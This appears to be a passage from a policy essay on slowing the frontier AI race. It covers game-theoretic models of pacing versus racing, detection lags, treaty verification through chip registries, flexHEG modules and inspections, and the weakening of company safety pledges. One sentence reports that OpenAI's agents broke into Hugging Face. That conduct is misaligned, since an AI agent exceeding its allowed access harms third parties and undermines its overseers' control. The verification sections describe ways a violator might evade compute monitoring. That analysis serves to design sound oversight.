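At a hazard of 0.3, the firms prefer the race, so there is no mutually beneficial agreement to enforce. At 0.7, both prefer pacing, but each would cheat if it expected no response, because cheating would then yield 0.455 instead of 0.4. If the rival would respond, a firm that starts a race ends up with only 0.370, so it has no incentive to cheat. At 1.2, a firm would not benefit from cheating even if its rival did not respond, so the threat is unnecessary.

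Theorem 1 in the paper gives the general rule, which has two cutoffs. The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is the extra growth each firm gets when both speed up together, and it equals 0.5 here. Below it, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing from a level start is not. The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, is the extra growth a firm gets from speeding up when its rival's speed is fixed, and it equals 1.0 here. Between the cutoffs, both plans are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but always racing is not, because a firm in the lead would do better to slow down for a while, even against a rival that never does.

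Risk may grow as capability gets further ahead of safety. In that case, the theorem uses an effective hazard, which is the constant rate of risk that would give racing the same value.

### What one race beneficiary does

The theorem assumes identical firms, but Proposition 3 in the same paper allows their profits to differ, provided that the hazard stays below a ceiling (1.0 in the example). Firms that start at the safety threshold can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each of them values pacing at least as highly as a race at every level of capability they would pass through. They can then enforce pacing with a grim trigger, under which they all pace until one deviates and race forever afterwards.

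Suppose the hazard is 0.7 and the second firm has an α of 3, perhaps because its income depends more on having the best model. The firm then values pacing at 1 / (3 − 0.5 × 2), or 0.5, and racing at 1 / (3 − 2 + 0.7), or about 0.59.

| Hazard of 0.7 | Both pace | Both race | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with α = 2 | 0.400 | 0.370 | Pacing |
| Firm with α = 3 | 0.500 | 0.588 | Racing |

The only punishment available for breaking the agreement is a race, which the second firm wants anyway because it benefits from racing. Joint pacing therefore fails, and the first firm has to race too.

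The second firm would accept pacing if the hazard rose to 1.0, or if safety progressed at 65% of racing speed instead of 50%, because it would then give up less growth by pacing.

### Why both outcomes can be stable, and what that leaves for diplomacy

In the middle region, two firms that both prefer pacing can still end up racing, and neither can stop the race by slowing down alone. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows why. The leader is at the safety threshold, the follower is a little behind, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader can race at once or stay at the threshold while the follower catches up.

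| What the leader does | What the follower does after catching up | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races at once | Never catches up | 0.345 |
| Waits on the threshold | Keeps racing | 0.340 |
| Waits on the threshold | Paces too | 0.370 |

The figures 0.345 and 0.340 are from the paper, and 0.370 follows from its formulas. Waiting is worthwhile only if the follower will reciprocate, so the firms face a trust problem, as in the stag hunt.

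A treaty in this region mainly has to change what each side expects, and diplomats can do that without any power to punish. They can agree on what counts as exceeding the safety threshold, and on what each side will do if the other exceeds it. They can also choose a starting date. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a companion paper from July in which stopping is permanent, suggests that a date matters when each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. With the paper's illustrative values and an average delay of two time units before a firm learns that its rival has stopped, its formulas give three levels of trust:

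| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Only an endless race |
| About 9% to 17% | An endless race, or both stop on an agreed date |
| Above about 17% | Going first is worthwhile, and an endless race between two willing firms becomes unlikely |

Stopping together therefore takes about half as much trust as stopping first, at least when news travels that slowly. The percentages are low because, in this example, stopping together is worth eight and a half times as much as racing forever. Governments that saw a smaller advantage in stopping together would need to trust each other more.

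When several agreements would be better than a race, the parties also have to settle on one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* recommends standing forums where developers can bargain, and research to identify solutions that stand out as obvious choices. The paper is about preventing conflict between separately built AI systems, but its advice also applies here. A round number or an existing testing standard may be a good basis for a limit simply because each side expects the other to think of it.

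Starting late makes diplomacy harder. If capability is already above the safety threshold, the firms have to pause and remain exposed to the danger until safety catches up. With the values used above, two evenly matched firms facing a hazard of 7% a year would wait up to about eight months, but would race if the wait had to be longer. At 12% a year, they would wait up to about 22 months. The plan also requires a leader to let its follower catch up before the two go on together. A government that sees its lead as a matter of national security may refuse to do that, even if a profit-maximising firm would accept.

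### How well do the assumptions hold?

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh extend one of their results from two firms to any number. If all firms can see each other, a firm that stops at a certain level of capability knows that every other firm will have reason to stop there too. An older model, in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), also gives similar results for two developers and for several. But the condition in Proposition 3 applies to each firm, so every extra player is another chance for it to fail. If each player independently had a 10% chance of preferring the race, the chance that none did would be 81% with two players and 35% with ten. The players that matter are those that could reach the frontier if the others slowed down, and there are far fewer of them than there are countries or AI companies.

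The firms in the model know the hazard and can see exactly where the safety threshold is, but real developers agree on neither. A firm that believed the hazard was 0.3 would value racing at 0.435 and pacing at 0.4, so it would behave like a race beneficiary even if its profits were the same as its rival's. Parties could also disagree in good faith about whether a new model had crossed the threshold, and a grim trigger would turn that disagreement into a race. An agreement would need a measurable proxy for safety, such as passing a set of tests, and would work only as well as the proxy tracked actual safety.

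A disaster would hit both firms, but each would lose only its future profits, which makes them surprisingly reckless. A 10% chance of disaster over ten years, which is lower than Hubinger's estimate for human extinction, corresponds to a hazard of about 0.105. At that hazard, racing is worth 0.475 and pacing 0.4, so two firms that cared only about profit would race.

Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of the harm to society. Extending their formula suggests that, at that hazard, firms would switch to pacing if a disaster did them harm equal to about 15 years of their earnings at the time, on top of their lost profits. Most people would consider extinction far worse than that, and so would most executives, who would die too. The calculation is less reassuring about accidents that mainly harm other people, such as a cyberattack on hospitals,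 because the developer might survive them with its profits intact. Liability laws could make the developer pay for some of that harm.

**Safety progress fixed from outside.** In the model, nothing the firms do affects *g*, yet both cutoffs depend on it:

| Speed of safety progress (*g*) | Permanent pacing possible above a hazard of | Racing no longer stable above |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
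| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

An agreement that moved staff and chips from capability work to safety research could raise *g* and so become easier to keep. But if slower development also slowed safety research, as some advocates of speed argue, it would lower *g* and weaken the agreement. There is little evidence on which effect is larger. The table also suggests that profit-seeking firms would give up more under a fixed ceiling, as in the Scher draft, than under one that rises with safety research, since a halt gives them no growth. People who want a halt can fairly reply that the danger may be high enough to justify one anyway, or that nobody knows how to measure *g*.

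The calculations also assume that each firm notices immediately when its rival speeds up. Hidden development makes pacing harder to sustain, except when the hazard is high.

### How much does the first defector gain?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, no firm ever wins the race. A firm that falls behind earns less, but it can always keep developing and so can always retaliate. Many people who worry about an AI race instead expect it to end with one side so far ahead that the other can't respond.

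Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a simple test of whether such an agreement is stable. Their report, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, is about security modules on AI chips that could prove what a chip had been doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules. In the test, the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth *V*, and losing it is worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, which is also worth 0. If the side that defects first wins with probability *p*, the expected value of defecting is *V* × (1 − *d*) × *p*. The agreement is stable if that is less than 1.

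In their main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Compliance is then the better choice as long as *p* is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. A state would have to think that defecting first gave it odds of about three to one. Other values give quite different answers:

| Highest chance of winning at which a state still complies | Catastrophe 5% | Catastrophe 10% | Catastrophe 30% |
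|---|---|---|---|
| Winning worth 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| Winning worth 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| Winning worth 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

Where the figure is below 50%, two equal states would reject the agreement even if defecting first brought no advantage, because an even race would be worth more to them. With a prize of 1.5, compliance is the better choice whatever the odds of winning once the chance of catastrophe exceeds one in three. (The report gives this threshold as 1/*V*, but its own inequality implies 1 − 1/*V*.)

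Aarne and Petrie admit that their result is sensitive to *V*. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between states that want little beyond what they have and states that value each additional unit of territory and resources equally. For the second kind of state, *V* would be between 2 and 10. They also concede that most states would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed by machines, which makes defection more tempting. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% in their example would fall to about 68%.

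The test is still useful because it focuses on *p*, which negotiators can influence. Aarne and Petrie conclude that chips that only report violations may support a more stable agreement than chips that prevent them. If everyone's chips can still do forbidden work, the side that discovers a violation can respond immediately. If the chips block that work, a state that secretly finds a way around the block could build up a lead while its rival's chips were still blocked. But with reporting alone, both sides keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power, so the agreement's collapse would start a sudden and very dangerous race. Blocking would be better if a few hours of cheating were enough to win, but Aarne and Petrie do not think that is plausible at present.

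A threat to retaliate also works only if there is enough time to carry it out. Han and colleagues simulated developers who copied whichever strategy earned the most. Ignoring safety made a developer 1.5 times as fast but put it at risk of losing everything. When the prize was close and large, all the developers would have been better off with safe development once that risk exceeded 33%, but the reckless strategy still spread at any risk below 78%. Adding developers who began safely and then copied their rival's last move did not change this result, though such developers could compete with reckless ones when the prize was distant. Similarly, Fearon argues that retaliation may be useless for enforcing settlements after civil wars, because a faction that seizes power with one betrayal can permanently disable its opponents.

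The threat of a renewed race deters cheating best when no single violation can be decisive. If a lead of a few months could become unbeatable, the parties to a treaty would have to detect cheating long before it produced such a lead.

### A long future makes agreements easier to enforce and harder to reach

In the bakers' case, patience helps because a baker who cares about next year has more to lose from a ruined agreement. Political scientists call this the shadow of the future and have generally considered it good for cooperation. Fearon argues that it also makes agreements harder to reach, because states must first settle on terms, and the longer an agreement will last, the more it is worth holding out for better ones.

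In his model, two states first bargain over two deals. Each prefers a different one, and both lose something every year until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a grim trigger as the punishment. In one of his examples, each state loses 5 a year without an agreement, while its preferred deal is worth 1 a year to it and the other is worth 0. If both discount the future at 10% a year, the average delay in the slowest equilibrium is one year. At 2%, his formula gives five years. The lower discount rate also lets the finished agreement survive a detection lag five times as long.

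The model allows only two possible deals, and Fearon acknowledges that allowing compromises might shorten the delay. Bargaining theory doesn't settle whether it would, since a state that wants to show it can hold out may have to wait longer when waiting does it little harm. Fearon also did not test the idea on a large set of cases.

Still, it explains why the United States and the Soviet Union spent the 1950s in an expensive arms race even though they expected to deal with each other for decades, which should have favoured cooperation. Poor monitoring was part of the reason, because the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory. But John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had another reason to wait. He wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", and that the United States should not give up this bargaining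 power for little in return. Some historians think American officials preferred the arms race to any available treaty. Fearon thinks Eisenhower and Dulles disliked its cost and were holding out for a better settlement.

Later talks also fit the theory. Once each side could count the other's missiles by satellite, the main obstacles to the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, were disputes over which weapons to count and how many each side could have.

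A similar standoff over AI is plausible. Even if both countries sincerely wanted a treaty, China has a reason to hold out while it catches up, and the United States could wait for its chip controls to weaken China. Fearon predicts that governments will bargain seriously only when they think an agreement would be enforceable, and will otherwise sign vague statements, discuss monitoring or not bargain at all. The incident channel between the United States and China fits that prediction, but two governments waiting for better terms could also agree to something equally vague.

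Fudenberg and Koh's model does not include bargaining over terms, so this problem does not arise in it. Even so, patience helps less in the model than in the bakers' case. It has no effect on the cutoffs when the hazard is constant, and it favours pacing only if the hazard keeps growing during the race.

Patience can make conflict more likely when the balance of power is shifting. Later work by Tingley finds that the more a side values the future, the more reason it has to choose a costly conflict now if it could otherwise lose bargaining strength. An AI leader that expects its follower to catch up is in this position. The follower may promise to respect today's terms, but it cannot easily prove that it won't demand better ones once the two are equal.

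## How quickly must a violation be detected, and can it be?

The threat of a renewed race deters cheating only if the other side finds out in time to respond. Until then, the cheater builds a lead, which it keeps when the race resumes. Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long the detection lag can be before an agreement to pace is no longer worth keeping.

### The longest lag that pacing can survive

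In this version of their model, a firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed time L. The firm then releases it and begins to profit, and its rival can see it. Suppose two firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its released models pull ahead of those of its rival, which is still pacing, for a time L, until the rival's response reaches the market. Both firms race from then on.

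B(L) is the value of this plan to the cheat, as a multiple of its present profits. Cheating pays if B(L) is greater than P(0), the value of permanent pacing. With the values used earlier (α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5), P(0) is 0.4. If the hazard above the safety threshold is a constant *h*, then

B(L) = (1 − e^(−(1.5 + *h*)L)) / (1.5 + *h*) + e^(−(1.5 + *h*)L) / (2 + *h*).

The first term is the profit made while the rival is still pacing, and the second is the profit from the race that follows. At a hazard of 0.7, cheating is worth 0.370 with no lag, 0.387 with a lag of 0.1 and 0.427 with a lag of 0.5. It therefore starts to pay somewhere between the last two. Setting B(L\*) equal to 0.4 gives the exact limit:

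L\* = −ln[0.8 × (1 − *h*) × (2 + *h*)] / (1.5 + *h*).

The figures below are calculated from these formulas.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds (L\*) | Cheat's extra profit by the time the response arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | No lag is short enough | |
| 0.55 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 84% |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag | |

Time in the model has no calendar unit, so an L\* of 0.20 cannot be converted to weeks. The last column gives the same limit without units. At a hazard of 0.7, pacing holds only if the rival responds before hidden work has raised the cheat's profits 22% above what it would have earned by pacing.

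Detection speed matters only between the two cutoffs, 0.5 and 1.0 here, and it matters most near the lower one, where the parties have the least to gain from the agreement (Proposition 4 in the paper).

The real time limit for detection is probably shorter. This version assumes that an unreleased model earns nothing and endangers nobody, but a real developer can use one to build its successor, so a hidden lead may grow faster the longer it stays hidden.

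### How long do models stay hidden now?

Companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and other improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023. A rival that relied on product launches to detect violations would find out at least weeks or months late, and later still if the violation began with the training run.

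The gap between companies' released and internal models could widen. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, while 20% expected public release. One of them predicted that companies would sell cheaper models trained on the output of a stronger, unreleased model. The sample is small, but if that prediction is right, released products will reveal less and less about the models a company has.

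A given delay in detection also allows more hidden progress than it used to. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to METR, an independent evaluator. At that rate, six weeks of undetected development produce roughly as much progress as twelve did a year earlier. An inspection schedule that was fast enough when governments signed a treaty might be too slow a year later.

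Forcing companies to release models sooner would shorten the lag but leave less time for safety testing, so it would be better for them to disclose their models before release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers report their internal models' capabilities and uses, the safeguards they apply and who oversees the models. Laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice already call for reports on risks from internal use. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is so unclear that internal systems already in use could escape these duties. The reports also go mainly to a company's own regulators, so they do little to reassure foreign governments.

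Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside a company could shorten the lag or remove it. The November findings came from such an arrangement and show how it might work between rivals. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could speed up other developers. Competitors therefore have to trust METR's account of much of the evidence. They might trust an evaluator they had helped choose, but Beijing would be unlikely to trust an American organisation that an American company had invited in.

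### How inspectors would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the computing a state declares obeys the rules, and that the state has declared all its large-scale computing.

Counting chips is the natural place to start. An international body could register each advanced chip at the factory and record every later sale or move. Owners would then have to account for any missing chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a registry, along with identity checks on buyers. A registry would work best for new chips, because states would have to declare the millions already sold, and smuggled chips are the least likely to be declared.

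Inspectors would look for undeclared data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper, lists methods a government can use without its rival's permission, including using satellites to look for large computing sites by their heat and appearance, monitoring electricity use, and rewarding insiders who report violations.

Inspectors at declared sites would need to know what the chips were doing. The developer would log each job, including its code, its data and the resulting model, and hand over a cryptographic commitment to the log. This is a short string computed from the records that reveals nothing about them, but would not match if the developer later substituted different ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes then sending the real records to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and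 guarded, and from which neither could extract the other's files. Software there could confirm that the records matched the commitment, rerun part of the job and test the model, and only the outcome of these checks would leave the data centre.

A dishonest developer might leave a job out of the log. To catch this, inspectors could tap the cables between chips, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. They could also measure how much electricity the chips use. If the logged jobs accounted for only 70% of it, the developer would have to explain the other 30%.

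The same records would help enforce Amodei's proposed waiting period, because a reliable log of which models ran on which chips would show when a company began using a new model in its own research.

Inspectors could also interview engineers, protect whistleblowers and follow up leads from intelligence agencies. These methods don't depend on accurate data from the chips, so they could expose cheating that had evaded chip-based monitoring.

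Baker and colleagues recommend using six largely independent layers of evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer had a 30% chance of exposing a violation in any month. Together they would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶). If one trick defeated all three technical layers, the other three would still have a 66% chance. Several mediocre methods can therefore work better than one good one, provided that they fail for different reasons.

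### Which parts are ready?

| Layer | What is available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Some leading chips can already prove what code they run and keep data encrypted during use | Protection against attacks by states, and a way to trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | The underlying networking and encryption technology is mature | Suitable taps, and a proven way to tell from the traffic that only the declared job ran |
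| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors could fit them to existing data centres | Accurate estimates of how much power each job should use, and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Nearly ready to use | Confidence that insiders would speak up |
| Interviews | Other inspection regimes have used them | A reliable way to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Evidence that a government can show to others |

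Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think teams might design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New mechanisms inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then sell enough to replace a meaningful share of the old ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes many of the proposed methods as early-stage, often no more than ideas.

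These estimates are informed guesses from 2025 about systems that nobody has built at scale, and they measure time from the start of a serious effort. Harack and colleagues say that without political will, AI computing will remain largely unverifiable. A government that postpones the engineering until it wants a treaty may then have to wait years before it can safely sign one. Until then, it would have to rely mainly on interviews, informants and spies, whose effectiveness Baker and colleagues consider unclear.

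### Can the chips report on themselves?

The most ambitious technical proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, the kind of security module whose effect on treaties Aarne and Petrie analysed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure containing an AI chip and a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor could certify that a model had used less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it used to sign its reports. It could also stop working unless it was updated regularly, perhaps every three months.

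Parts of this design already exist. Chips with confidential computing encrypt data so that even the machine's owner can't read it. But according to Petrie and colleagues, in April 2025 this did not yet work for jobs spread across several AI chips, such as frontier training. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would support such jobs. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

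Trust in the manufacturer is harder to establish. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it. The second processor in a flexHEG could be a simpler chip, which would be easier to produce under joint supervision. Aarne and Petrie suggest having representatives of both sides in the factory and examining one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random, in detail.

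| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Aarne and Petrie give the figure for 1,000 devices, and the others follow from the same formula. Sampling would probably expose secret training of a frontier model, because that would need thousands of compromised devices. It would be almost useless against a thief copying a finished model, who might need to compromise only one.

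### Why inspection can threaten the inspected

Better technology may not be enough, because a state that complies still has other secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side can exploit what it learns, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

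In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches. Suppose a secret attempt costs 0.1 and has a 10% chance of success, and that success would be worth 8. The attempt is then worth 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7. Suppose also that the agreement gives the first state a reward of 2, which it loses if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons are then visible, or if the other state detects the attempt. If the chance of detecting an unsuccessful attempt is *t*, the expected loss is 2 × (0.1 + 0.9*t*). This exceeds 0.7 when *t* is above about 28%. (The numbers are invented, and they ignore discounting.)

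The agreement needs no inspectors if satellites and spies already provide a 30% chance of detecting a violation, but if they provide only 15%, the watching state will ask to send inspectors. Those inspectors might also learn where the watched state's defences are weak. If attacking with that knowledge would be worth more to the watching state than the agreement, the watched state has good reason to keep inspectors out, even if it intends to comply.

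Coe and Vaynman find in three settings that governments resist inspections that rivals could exploit, and that arms agreements tend to cover weapons that can be monitored without such inspections. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, and the period's most successful agreement covered large warships, which governments could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most superpower deals covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory.

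Coe and Vaynman estimate that nearly two-fifths of the world's arming over the last two hundred years took place in these three rivalries, so the cases are important. It is less clear from the historical record that secrecy mattered more than other factors. Fearon, for instance, thinks American hopes of better terms also delayed a deal in the 1950s.

### Model weights and military computers

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are an extreme case of this problem. An inspector who copies the file of weights has the whole model, whereas one who photographs a missile has only a picture. A leak of the leader's weights through inspections could close the capability gap overnight, so the leader would have to worry more about the inspectors than about violations.

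Unlike a human visitor, software can also examine the weights, report one fact about them and delete the rest. If the neutral data centre worked as intended, it would largely remove the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. It would also be a very attractive target for spies, because it would process the secrets of every laboratory under the treaty. Harack and colleagues list designing a centre that could withstand such attacks as one of the problems that still need research.

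AI companies have valuable secrets to protect besides their model weights. The evidence Anthropic redacted was about how it was speeding up its research, and a competitor could use it without having any of Anthropic's models. If an inspector told a rival only that a certain training method worked, that might save the rival months of experiments.

Military computing is even harder to verify, because a state might accept a test of its commercial chatbot but refuse to let anyone examine the system that plans its air defences. Harack and colleagues judge that detailed rules for AI weapons can be verified only to a very limited extent now, and still only to a limited extent after five years of work. But exempting military data centres from a treaty would encourage governments to move forbidden work there. Under the earlier assumptions about speed, 5,000 exempt H100s would reach the Scher draft's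 ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in under five days.

States could reduce the conflict by keeping AI data centres away from military bases, so that inspectors would see less on the way in. Harack and colleagues also suggest studying containerised data centres, which inspectors could check and seal before the army moved them to a secret location.

The parties could also delay verification until the information is less sensitive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that delay counts fully towards the detection lag. A month's wait might do no harm if the race is very dangerous, because the parties would have little wish to cheat, but it might destroy the agreement if the hazard is just above the lower cutoff.

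### What chip monitoring misses

Baker and colleagues designed their layers to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months. That would cover today's frontier training but not every rule that governments might adopt. A thousand H100s at half capacity would take very different times to break different limits:

| Limit on training | Time for 1,000 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (the Scher ceiling) | 23 days |
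| 4 × 10²⁴ (the scale of DeepSeek-R1) | Three months |
| 10²⁶ | Six years |

A violator could spread the thousand chips over ten buildings, each of which might use no more electricity than a large supermarket. Harack and colleagues conservatively assume that developers will be able to train models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. Small hidden sites are therefore a much more serious threat to a strict cap than to a loose one. Some people want a strict cap because nobody knows where the danger begins, but it would be harder to verify.

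Better algorithms gradually let small sites do work that once required large ones. If they halved the computing needed for a given ability every year (an invented rate), then in less than seven years, work that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁴. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose lowering the cap whenever developers reach an existing standard of performance with less compute. This would keep the cap meaningful, but inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, and owners of previously legal computers would become subject to regulation.

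Satellites and power meters cannot detect an idea for a better algorithm, so enforcing the Scher draft's restrictions on research would have to rely mostly on interviews, whistleblowers and espionage. Those methods work best when many people know a secret, but a handful of loyal researchers could make an important discovery. They would still need chips to test it at scale, which would give inspectors a second chance to catch them.

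### False alarms

Honest parties can also appear to be in violation, because a faulty meter, a badly kept log or an unusual scientific calculation might resemble forbidden training. Fudenberg and Koh leave this out of their model, in which firms see each other's progress late but accurately. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state can miss a violation but never detects one that didn't happen.

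Suppose inspectors check 200 data centres every month, and each check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm. They can expect 2.4 false alarms a year, with a 91% chance of at least one. If a single alarm ended the agreement permanently (a "grim trigger"), the agreement would probably not survive its first year even if everybody complied. If one real violation also occurred each year, and inspectors had a 90% chance of catching it, only about 27% of alarms would be genuine.

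Expecting such mistakes also makes parties less patient. An agreement that will soon collapse by accident is worth less to them, so they have less to lose by cheating first, and violations must be detected sooner to deter cheating.

Requiring a second, independent check with the same error rates would reduce false alarms to about one every 400 years, while still catching 81% of real violations. This is another argument for using several layers, but the checks must be independent. A power meter and a network tap might not be, because the same unfamiliar program could cause errors in both.

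Some evidence would remain ambiguous even if inspectors had excellent access. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it. The stakes were lower than in a treaty dispute, and both sides had reason to cooperate. American and Chinese inspectors would probably take longer to agree on whether a suspicious training run was a violation, and a violator could use that time to extend its lead.

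## Can firms restrain one another without a treaty between states?

The few companies at the frontier could slow down long before treaty inspectors were ready to check on them. Most of these companies operate under the same government, and their engineers understand one another's methods. But they compete for customers, staff and investment, and their past promises of restraint have tended to weaken as that competition grew.

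### What became of the earlier pledges

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-minded rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. OpenAI is not known to have acted on this clause. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release and protect the model weights, and others joined later. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 of the companies on what they had disclosed, and the average score was just over 50%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting weights, although a company may protect its weights well without disclosing how.

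At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

Anthropic made the strongest promise of this kind in 2023, when it said it would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued mainly that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. It kept a commitment to publish regular risk reports.

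In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains Anthropic's wider strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits choose the company because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

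The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to improve the race, which pushes others to race too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the harm outweighs the benefit if even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company can influence others from second place. Chris Painter of METR worried in February that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

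Anthropic's reasoning fits most of the models described earlier, in which holding back alone against a determined rival is a poor choice. But the same reasoning applied in 2023, when the company made its pledge to pause. Such a pledge is valuable mainly because it binds a company when pausing would put it at a disadvantage, so the reversal gives other firms and governments a reason to discount similar pledges.

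A company can still pause development briefly on its own. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By early September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra.

### Promises that depend on other firms

| Promise | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| To stop if the firm's own safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | Rivals that promised nothing gain ground |
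| To keep up safeguards unless a rival goes ahead without them | A clause in Anthropic's earlier safety policy | One careless rival releases the others |
| To stop if a shared evaluator finds a danger in anyone's model | A 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett | Firms must admit the evaluator, and antitrust law may forbid the deal |

The conditional clause in the table lets a firm respond to its rivals only by relaxing its own commitments. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that developers, cloud companies and government agencies also make conditional promises to act. They would file plans with a public authority stating what they would do if particular things went wrong, and could post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act. Each firm would then know, before a crisis began, how the others intended to respond.

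Alaga and Schuett's scheme, coordinated pausing, goes further. If a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause related work until someone has dealt with the problem. In one version, the firms all hire the same auditor. This would reduce suspicion that a rival had passed an easier test, but the auditor would hold every firm's secrets.

Penalties are harder to set in a voluntary pact than in a law, because firms can refuse to join. Suppose membership is worth 10 to a firm because its rivals slow down too, complying costs 4, and secret cheating would save that 4 and bring in another 5. The auditor catches half of all cheats but also penalises 5% of honest firms by mistake. The penalty must exceed 20 to deter cheating, but stay below 120 or honest firms won't join. If some rivals stay out and membership is worth only 5, the upper limit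 also falls to 20, and no penalty will do both jobs. (The numbers are invented.)

### What the companies and their staff proposed in 2026

On 28 July employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They said that companies and countries faced strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow the frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they were asking to prepare for coordination, not to change the pace immediately. He counted 1,224 signatures. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later gave the total as 1,324, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

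The government had already shown that it could restrict access to individual models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. The letter, however, was about how fast frontier AI as a whole advances.

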